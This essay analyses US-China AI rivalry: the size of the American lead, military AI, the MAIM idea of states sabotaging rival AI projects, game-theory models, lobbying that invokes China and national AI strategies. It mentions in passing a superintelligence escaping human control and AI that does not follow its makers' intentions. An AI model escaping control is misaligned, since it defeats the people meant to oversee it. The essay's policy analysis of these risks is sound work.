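The United States may already have a large enough lead over China in AI to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limiting American companies' compute would use up part of that lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. If companies instead held back finished models for six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for new models to learn from. On this view, the United States could regulate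 its own companies without first extending its lead or reaching an agreement with China.

Qian objects that no lead would ever be judged large enough. Chinese models trailed in tests throughout the past year, yet talk of China catching up continued, and American policy in practice treats a larger lead as always better. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. The United States already had an edge over China in September 2026, but Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because the country would lose that edge.

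Export controls can also undo some of the benefit of a larger lead, because they may raise enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody can measure enmity between governments this precisely, but the example shows why a larger lead doesn't necessarily make the leader more careful. Supporters of the controls could answer much of this objection by saying at what lead they would slow down and what they would do with the time.

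## Military programmes and the threat of sabotage

In October 2022 the United States justified its first chip controls by arguing that China was using advanced computing to build weapons and to make military decisions faster and more accurately. Fear of a rival's armed forces therefore affects companies that do not sell weapons. It can also feed a security dilemma, in which one state's military programme makes a rival feel threatened and respond with its own.

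### From Chinese missiles to American drones

One chain of reactions began well before most governments took AGI seriously. In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an effort to regain a military edge that China and Russia had eroded, partly by acquiring accurate long-range missiles. His deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomous machines at the centre of the effort. Chinese military writers followed this closely and increasingly wrote about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, plan operations and control weapons. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that such warfare was approaching. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up work on uncrewed, intelligent combat forces.

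In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon put about $500 million into Replicator in the 2024 financial year and requested the same amount for 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds, though much of that was for older projects.

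Hicks's statement is good evidence that fear of China influenced American spending. But she was worried about the size of China's forces, not its AI, so the American AI programme was a response to an ordinary military build-up. The war in Ukraine, where both armies were using huge numbers of cheap drones, would also have pushed the Pentagon towards such a programme.

The Chinese response is harder to trace. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed aircraft, undersea vehicles and ground robots through Beijing, but such machines take years to develop, so few of them can have been a response to Replicator. China publishes no comparable budget figure for military AI. Its planners also had to decide whether to prepare for the thousands of systems planned under Replicator or the hundreds delivered by the August 2025 deadline, and a cautious planner would prepare for the thousands.

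In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend), which is racing in the strict sense. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a think-tank report on reducing the risk of war between the two countries, recommended limiting China's military AI while advancing America's. Although an American planner can regard both steps as prudent, the combination looks like a bid for superiority to a Chinese planner.

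### The fear of deciding too slowly

A state that keeps humans in charge of its weapons may worry that a rival will act faster without them. This worry is easy to justify in close-range defence. Suppose a warship detects 30 drones ten kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 200 seconds. If an officer takes ten seconds to check and approve each shot, the crew can fire at only 20 of them. Software that needs one second per drone can fire at all 30 in half a minute. The officer would have been fast enough for 20 drones, so a rival that builds more can push a cautious navy towards automation, even if the rival keeps people in charge of its own weapons.

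For decades, navies have used guns such as the American Phalanx, which can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

There is less evidence for planning and command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, software produced battle plans within about ten seconds, while a human staff needed roughly 15 minutes, but some of its plans weren't workable, which limits the value of the extra speed.

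Speed could also cause an unwanted war. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from CSIS, another Washington think tank, sets out the argument that fast autonomous weapons could escalate a fight by accident and make it harder for states to signal their intentions. A government can show restraint by holding its fire, for example, only if its opponent has time to notice. But according to the study, researchers have done little to test these claims.

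Much of the delay in a crisis would remain even if weapons could fire without an officer's approval. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a simulated Chinese cyber campaign against the United States, the attacker measured success mainly by how much time it gained while American leaders worked out what was happening and got their ports running again. When the American team protected the main transport hubs, the attacker went back to the ports and also targeted logistics software.

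Relying on AI also gives an opponent something new to attack. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that interference with military AI will do more harm as armed forces depend more on it. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military use AI to support "mission command", in which senior officers set goals and subordinates decide how to reach them. Using AI this way can speed up decisions while still leaving them to people.

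### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that fears a rival's AI could also attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could stop states from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

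If one state builds superintelligence first, its rivals lose whether or not that state keeps control of the AI. They therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They think it already describes the position of the AI powers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

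A rival would escalate in steps, beginning by spying on the project. It could then bribe an insider or use hackers to secretly spoil training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. The next step would be missile strikes, although Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. Finally, a rival could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

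A simple calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let G be the gain from a successful bid for dominance, L the loss if rivals disable the project, and q the probability that they do. The bid is worth making only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which means

q < G/(G + L)

If the prize is worth five times the loss from failure, rivals need a better than five-in-six chance of stopping the project to make it unattractive. A bigger prize raises this threshold, but it also gives rivals more reason to attack.

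Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state buried its data centres to protect its AI project, building them would take three to five times as long as above ground, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Insiders and hackers could still reach the finished project.

### Would the threat work?

A rival has to notice a bid for dominance in time to stop it, which may be difficult because training a superintelligence might look much like training the next commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply much of the information needed to tell the two apart. They also suggest inspections, with AI helping to protect commercial secrets. Spying on an ordinary technology company may well be easy, but companies would tighten their security if they expected sabotage.

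States would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to separate destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that a rival doesn't attack a hospital's data centre. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, points out that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise red line. A vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away, but could also lead to an attack that neither side expected.

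Even a rival that knew what to attack might not be able to do enough damage. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible because neither country can hit the other's AI industry hard enough without nuclear weapons. Part of the difficulty is that computing power is dispersed. If an attack destroyed a site with a tenth of a developer's computing power and the remaining sites took over its work, a 100-day training run would take 111 days. The insiders and hackers that Hendrycks and colleagues mention could partly overcome this, since one piece of corrupted software could spoil the work at every site. But the developer could repair the software and start again, so the rival would have to keep finding new ways in.

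The remaining worry is escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this danger by developing better cyber weapons for disabling AI projects and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, but leaders would also find such an attack easier to order. Mueller notes that a state could instead place likely targets near civilians, so that the prospect of escalation helps to deter an attack.

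MAIM also requires each state to leave its most valuable projects open to attack. In the United States, companies own these projects and would have to accept that risk on the country's behalf. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Washington would probably take more control over AI if China began sabotaging American projects. Sabotage might therefore turn a commercial project into the state programme that China feared.

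In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new military uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If that worked, a state would have less reason to attack first, because it could survive coming second in the race. But the strategy would not limit the danger of a superintelligence that escapes control.

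### When both sides sabotage each other

In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the threat of sabotage deters states from bidding for dominance, so if deterrence works, no state has to carry out the threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese paths to AGI and finds a worse outcome. Its first game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which economic growth is highest if both states cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

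In an invented example, two states would each grow by 6 if left alone. Sabotage reduces the attacker's growth by 1 and the victim's by 4, and each state values its own growth plus half its lead over the other.

| This state's choice | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 0.5 |
| Sabotage | 6.5 | 1 |

Each state does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1 instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. They choose sabotage because they care about their relative position. If each state counted only a quarter of its lead in its payoff, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile and both would cooperate.

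Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and weapons that AGI might suddenly make possible, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the chance to punish cheating made restraint easier to sustain in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that doesn't follow its makers' intentions. His models support Hendrycks and colleagues' view that AI powers have reason to sabotage each other, but offer little support for the hope that this will produce calm.

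Researchers also use games with human players to study when a state would attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game designed to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take. RAND presents the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, so they aren't yet an estimate of how likely sabotage is.

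In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games run between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploited American anger over AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. MAIM depends on a state knowing that a rival has attacked it and why, so this confusion could lead a government to retaliate for something the rival didn't do.

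Such games are weak evidence of what governments would do. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that organisers usually run too few games to control for differences between players, and that games push players towards action. A player who has two hours and has come to make decisions is less free to wait than an official in a real crisis.

### Would AGI upset nuclear deterrence?

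The case for sabotage rests partly on the belief that superintelligence would leave other states defenceless. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote a chapter for the collection by Mitre and colleagues, argues that this is wrong for states with nuclear weapons. Such a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a much stronger enemy can't safely invade it. The United States can neither remove North Korea's government by force nor make it give up its weapons programme, even though North Korea has a tiny economy, 2 per cent of China's population and thousands fewer warheads than the United States.

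To change this, AGI would have to let a state either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them in flight. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores more or less at once. If there were 100 such targets and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, it would destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the attacker couldn't know which of these figures was right. The defender can also add decoys and move its weapons at random, and no intelligence could predict random moves that it can't observe.

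A perfect missile shield would be harder still, and it would stop only missiles. A state could smuggle nuclear weapons into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia already seems to be working on systems such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, to get around American missile defences.

Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first wouldn't bring enough military advantage to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. If he is right, the prize in the models of racing is smaller than many people assume. He makes an exception for an AGI that could control leaders' minds, but thinks this fanciful. He also argues that if AGI could do literally anything, racing to build it would make little sense, because no state could trust even its own leaders with it.

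Fearon's argument answers only half of the case for sabotage, because he takes no position on whether AI could escape human control. It also offers no reassurance to most states, which have no nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons do not prevent crises either. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail over one with a stronger army. A modest improvement in one side's ability to strike first could lead the other to build more weapons and keep them at a riskier level of readiness.

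Leaders might also not believe Mueller. He thinks their expectations of AGI matter more for peace than what it can do. A government that thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack even if it is wrong. Mueller therefore advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but companies that need investment have good reason to exaggerate.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can protect its projects, but this costs money up front and attackers look for whatever remains exposed. It can threaten to retaliate, but this may not deter a rival that expects its sabotage to stay secret. Threatening only the attacker's own AI industry would not help much either, since a state that is losing the race may gladly give up its weaker programme to stop the stronger one. A state can also reassure its rival by sharing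 technology or being open about its plans, although a reputation for hostility is slow to change. Mueller particularly favours backup capacity and better ways of identifying attackers, because neither makes a rival much less safe.

He also doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. China might let the Americans build AGI first, spy on the results and try to put them to better use. A country that learns from American models would lose some of that knowledge if it disabled the companies that make them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

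### What both states have agreed to

The United States and China have accepted some limits on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) calls the agreement modest in scope but a possible basis for further restraint.

Both states could agree to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans without giving up much. If Fearon is right that no first strike can reliably destroy a well-hidden nuclear force, a president doesn't need a machine to launch missiles within seconds. The agreement also allows AI to supply the warnings and recommendations on which a president would act. It could come under strain if leaders began to fear that a first strike could destroy their nuclear forces.

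In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding at their meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that neither side included this understanding in a written statement after the talks, so its exact terms are not public.

Much depends on what "involved" means. An officer who approves each of 30 shots is involved, and so is one who presses a button once and lets software choose all 30 targets. Liao, who supports the understanding, warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Without them, the two governments will find it hard to say which decisions a person must make.

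## How fear of a rival enters domestic decisions

Officials who fear a rival's AI still need others at home to approve budgets, bills and permits. Many of those people support or oppose a measure for reasons unrelated to the rival, so even when a politician cites China, China may not have changed the decision.

### From a foreign plan to a domestic rule

Fear of a rival usually enters a domestic decision when someone with a stake in the outcome warns about that rival. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American companies soon began citing the threat. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for billions in public money, warning American intelligence officials that his company had to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington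 an AI race*. When senators questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2018 about the misuse of users' data, he warned them that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovations such as facial recognition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his prepared notes also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

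Companies then present a domestic dispute as a question of national position. For example, AI companies and authors disagree about whether companies may train models on copyrighted books. In its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy, OpenAI presented looser copyright rules as a way to beat China. Transformer found that the comments mentioned China more than 30 times, and in every proposal. Companies have argued for military budgets in the same way. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

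When a government fears a rival, people who favor caution have to show that it won't lose the country its lead in AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each month gained matters more to national security than any danger oversight could reduce. This belief is hard to refute because experts dispute the size of the lead, and nobody can say exactly how a testing rule would change it. Many supporters of regulation accept the burden of proof anyway. When Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, launched a plan for AI rules in 2023, he said that innovation "must be our north star" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead.

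People also cite competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight chip controls so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Since all of them cite this competition, it can't by itself explain which policy a government chooses.

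### Decisions in which the rival was cited

Invoking China has had mixed results in actual decisions, though Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Opponents argued on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, he gave a different reason in his veto message, that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. AI companies based in his state had also lobbied against the bill and could threaten to take jobs elsewhere, so the China argument may have added little.

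A year later Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". The House passed the ban in May 2025, but as part of a tax and spending bill that most Republicans supported for other reasons. In July the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Senators wanted to keep state laws that protected children and performers, and many Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. President Trump couldn't repeal state AI laws by executive order, but that December he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

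The timing of a decision sometimes shows that fear of a rival didn't cause it. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order requiring AI companies to share safety-test results with the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks said it showed that Trump was right to revoke the order. But the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order six months earlier, so R1 was only a justification added afterwards.

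Rivalry with China mattered more in May 2026. Officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The White House drafted an executive order under which companies would volunteer new models for government testing 14 to 90 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). On 21 May, Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

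Trump had just heard other reasons to postpone the order. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all phoned to object, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks feared that the voluntary review would become mandatory in practice and that later American governments would abuse it. MundoNow's *Trump frena orden sobre inteligencia artificial tras presión de David Sacks* (2026) reports that he also argued reviews would hurt competition with China. Others in the industry feared for their profits, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports another explanation from officials, that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

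By 2 June Trump had signed a revised order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to review frontier models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order is still voluntary, and the government can't use it to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The China argument and the lobbying together delayed the order by less than two weeks and may have helped cut the longest review from 90 days to 30.

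Even the original draft posed little threat to the American lead. If every company had waited the full 90 days, each model would have come out three months late. The companies could have trained their next models during the review, so the delay would have stayed at three months instead of growing with each model, and China was more than six months behind. Trump only had to say that the order might get in the way, without rebutting this calculation.

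### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned that talking about an AI race carries dangers of its own, besides those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) develops the point, arguing that people who see AI research as a fierce contest are less likely to take precautions or talk to the other side, even if the contest is imaginary.

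Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The fiction is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He accepts that AI might at some point let a leader make its advantage permanent, so his main dispute with the race's promoters is over what China is doing.

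China's public behaviour gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's view some support. Its government hasn't tried to gather the country's compute into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Z.ai has raised about $2 billion from investors, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. These examples come from Transformer, whose reporter is one of his co-authors. Transformer's main funder also funds work on catastrophic risks.

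Talk of a race could nevertheless bring one about. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Washington released its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In the United States, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules.

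The Shanghai remark is an anecdote and doesn't show that American talk of a race changed a Chinese decision. China's reactions to American actions are much better documented. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which export controls lead to Chinese retaliation and then to tougher controls. But China would have had reason to retaliate even if American officials had never mentioned a race.

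Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, compare the AI industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They also doubt that the American government is consistently racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. This weakens their warning a little. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and if neither government is clearly racing to superintelligence nine years later, such talk must lead to racing either fairly weakly or slowly.

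### Would looser rules protect the lead?

Abiri leaves open whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He argues that countries drop safeguards to get ahead and all become less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation". Dropping safeguards would make sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down significantly, and if coming first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

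He thinks leads in AI disappear within months. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. It fell even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, nearly twelve times as much as Chinese companies. But a small gap in scores can represent months of progress, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of about seven months since 2023. In that sense the American lead has lasted, because American companies have kept renewing it.

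Abiri uses examples from other industries to argue that rules needn't slow companies down. Environmental standards, for example, didn't destroy carmaking and in his view helped to create Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD. He also argues that clear rules can speed up investment, since companies hesitate when they don't know what they might be liable for. Both points are reasonable, but they have little bearing on a rule that makes a company hold back a finished model, because such a rule delays the release, even if only by a month.

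Abiri is more convincing on security. He argues that a rival soon acquires whatever dangerous capabilities the leader has rushed out, so the leader has given up its safeguards for a brief advantage. Some people would still make that trade because they accept what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". They expect any gap to keep growing once AI systems do most AI research, so a lead of a few months could become permanent. Abiri replies that countries racing towards that point would deploy AGI they can't control. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely a loss of control is, and in the RAND model that likelihood also determines whether states race or hold back.

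### Rules adopted in spite of the rivalry

Critics of talk about an AI race can underrate the rivalry itself. The United States and China have restricted each other's supplies of chips and minerals at real cost to their own companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. A company that profits from a threat may still be describing it accurately. Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, it could still be competing hard to spread AI through its economy and armed forces.

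Rivalry also hasn't stopped either country from regulating. China adopted binding rules for generative AI in July 2023. Between the draft and the final version, officials dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. They kept security assessments, algorithm registration and a duty to respect "core socialist values". Competition with America may explain why they relaxed the rules, but Abiri acknowledges that evidence of Beijing's motives is circumstantial. Chinese companies would have wanted easier rules in any case.

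In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower successor to SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Texas adopted binding AI laws the same year. American states can therefore regulate AI while Washington competes with China, even when the president objects that their laws endanger the country's lead.

China's rules mostly concern what AI services may tell the public, and California's mostly concern what companies must disclose. None of these rules limits how quickly a company may build a more capable model. They show that competing states can regulate AI, but not that such states would accept a rule that would slow their AI development considerably.

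### How much of the pace rivalry explains

Rivalry could influence many decisions and still explain little of the pace of AI development, because private companies pay for most of that development. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer. Even $200 billion, the lowest amount that phrase could mean, is about 15 times the Pentagon's request.

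The Chinese state probably pays a larger share, though local governments and state banks also contribute and nobody outside the government knows the total. China's third national chip fund has 344 billion yuan, or about 69 billion a year if it spent everything in five years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance alone planned to invest about 160 billion yuan in 2026. Private money therefore appears to matter more than central government funds in China too.

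These sums show who pays but don't explain why. A government can raise private spending without funding it, and some of the ways it does this depend on the rivalry. Export controls on chips leave more of Nvidia's scarce supply for American buyers. Faster permits for power stations make data centres cheaper to build, and military contracts reassure investors. *US-China AI Race*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, adds that industry and security officials use the rivalry to resist antitrust and privacy rules.

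The table shows how much such help could matter. It assumes $200 billion of private spending and $13.4 billion of public spending, and it generously attributes all of the public money to rivalry with China. The first column shows how much rivalry-driven help raises private spending.

| Rise in private spending due to state help | Share of all spending that rivalry explains |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
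| 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 38% |

If private spending were $400 billion, the first figure would fall to 3 per cent. The other figures depend mostly on the size of the rise, which nobody has measured. Rivalry would probably affect capabilities less than it affects spending, because capability rises more slowly than compute.

Much of the private spending would probably continue even if the two countries were reconciled. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers, staff and investors, and one that slowed down would lose them to another American company. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, points to venture capital, which funds unprofitable young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. AGI suits these investors because its promise is vast and too vague for them to tell easily whether it has failed. The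 argument is theoretical and fits start-ups better than Google or Microsoft, which can pay for data centres out of their profits.

Some government support for AI would continue even without a foreign rival. In May 2026, Trump also defended AI because it was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax, largely to attract them from one another. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law before companies began warning about Chinese AI. But without a rival, Washington would have much less reason to restrict chip sales or buy autonomous weapons. Opponents of state AI laws would also lose one of their main arguments, though companies would still dislike following many different laws.

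To separate the effect of the rivalry from that of the market, researchers would need an event that changed only the rivalry. If companies revised their investment plans after a diplomatic truce or a scare about China, while demand for their products stayed the same, the rivalry would probably be the reason. DeepSeek's R1 doesn't meet this test, because it both alarmed Washington and suggested that AI could be much cheaper. Investors responded by selling Nvidia's shares. If they had mainly expected a stronger China to make America spend more on AI, they would have had reason to buy. The sell-off reflected only one day's judgement, however, and American companies went on to invest more.

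Companies' internal records could show whether executives discuss China when they approve a data centre or only when they talk to Congress. Researchers could also compare bills whose opponents cited China with similar bills whose opponents didn't, and see how many of each passed. Nobody appears to have published a study of either kind. Abiri, AI Now Institute and Transformer document who cites China and what they stand to gain, but an argument can be common without changing many decisions. Spending totals can't show which explanation is right, because they could rise together under either one, as with Richardson's equations.

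## What the American and Chinese AI strategies reveal

National AI strategies contain governments' own accounts of their motives, which spending totals don't show. If a state is reacting to a rival, its strategy should contain measures that would be pointless if it had no rival.

### How to read a strategy

An AI strategy has several audiences. Provincial leaders in China read national plans to learn what Beijing will reward, companies in both countries look for subsidies and lighter rules, and each government's analysts study the other's documents. A strategy is therefore a public signal, and readers need to check its words against budgets, deadlines and what the government did next.

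The documents can be compared on five points: which rival each one names, what goal it sets, when it aims to reach that goal, how much money it commits, and what limits it puts on unsafe AI.

Whether a strategy names a rival can be a misleading sign of how much rivalry shaped it. Chinese planners seldom name foreign countries in their strategies, whereas American officials win support at home by naming China. A better sign is a measure that the government would drop if the rival disappeared. For example, a country without a rival has little reason to restrict chip sales, but any country with an ageing population might want AI in its hospitals.

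### Where China's 2017 plan came from

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025, and be the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, which is growth of 20 to 22 per cent a year.

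China's State Council wrote, without naming a rival, that "the world's major developed countries" were making AI a major strategy and that China should build a first-mover advantage. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

AlphaGo's victories at Go and a set of American policy reports may have prompted China's 2017 AI plan. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017, two months before the State Council issued the plan, it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The Obama administration published several reports on AI policy between the two matches. The New York Times reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government called AlphaGo's win a Sputnik moment for China. In 2018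 the newspaper described the Chinese plan as remarkably similar to the American reports.

China's interest in AI was older, though. In 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, urged the government to back a national AI project. That July the State Council included AI in "Internet+", a programme to spread digital technology through the economy. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. It came two months after Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo and five months before the first of the American reports, but its stated purpose was to carry out the 2015 policy. According to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), China's technology giants invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes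 a surge of private investment when that year's national AI plan came out.

AlphaGo and the American reports probably help explain why AI rose from one item in a digital programme to a national strategy with targets for 2030, but not why China wanted AI in the first place. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that Wang Zhigang, then vice-minister of science and technology, called the plan a major step towards innovation-driven development and global leadership in science. The professors' account is second-hand, and the drafts that might settle the question aren't public.

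The government acted on the plan quickly, and in December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own action plan for 2018 to 2020, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. In January 2026 the ministry estimated that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and above the target for 2030. Some of that total may reflect generous counting, since officials have considerable freedom to decide which companies belong to the core industry.

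### How Washington answered

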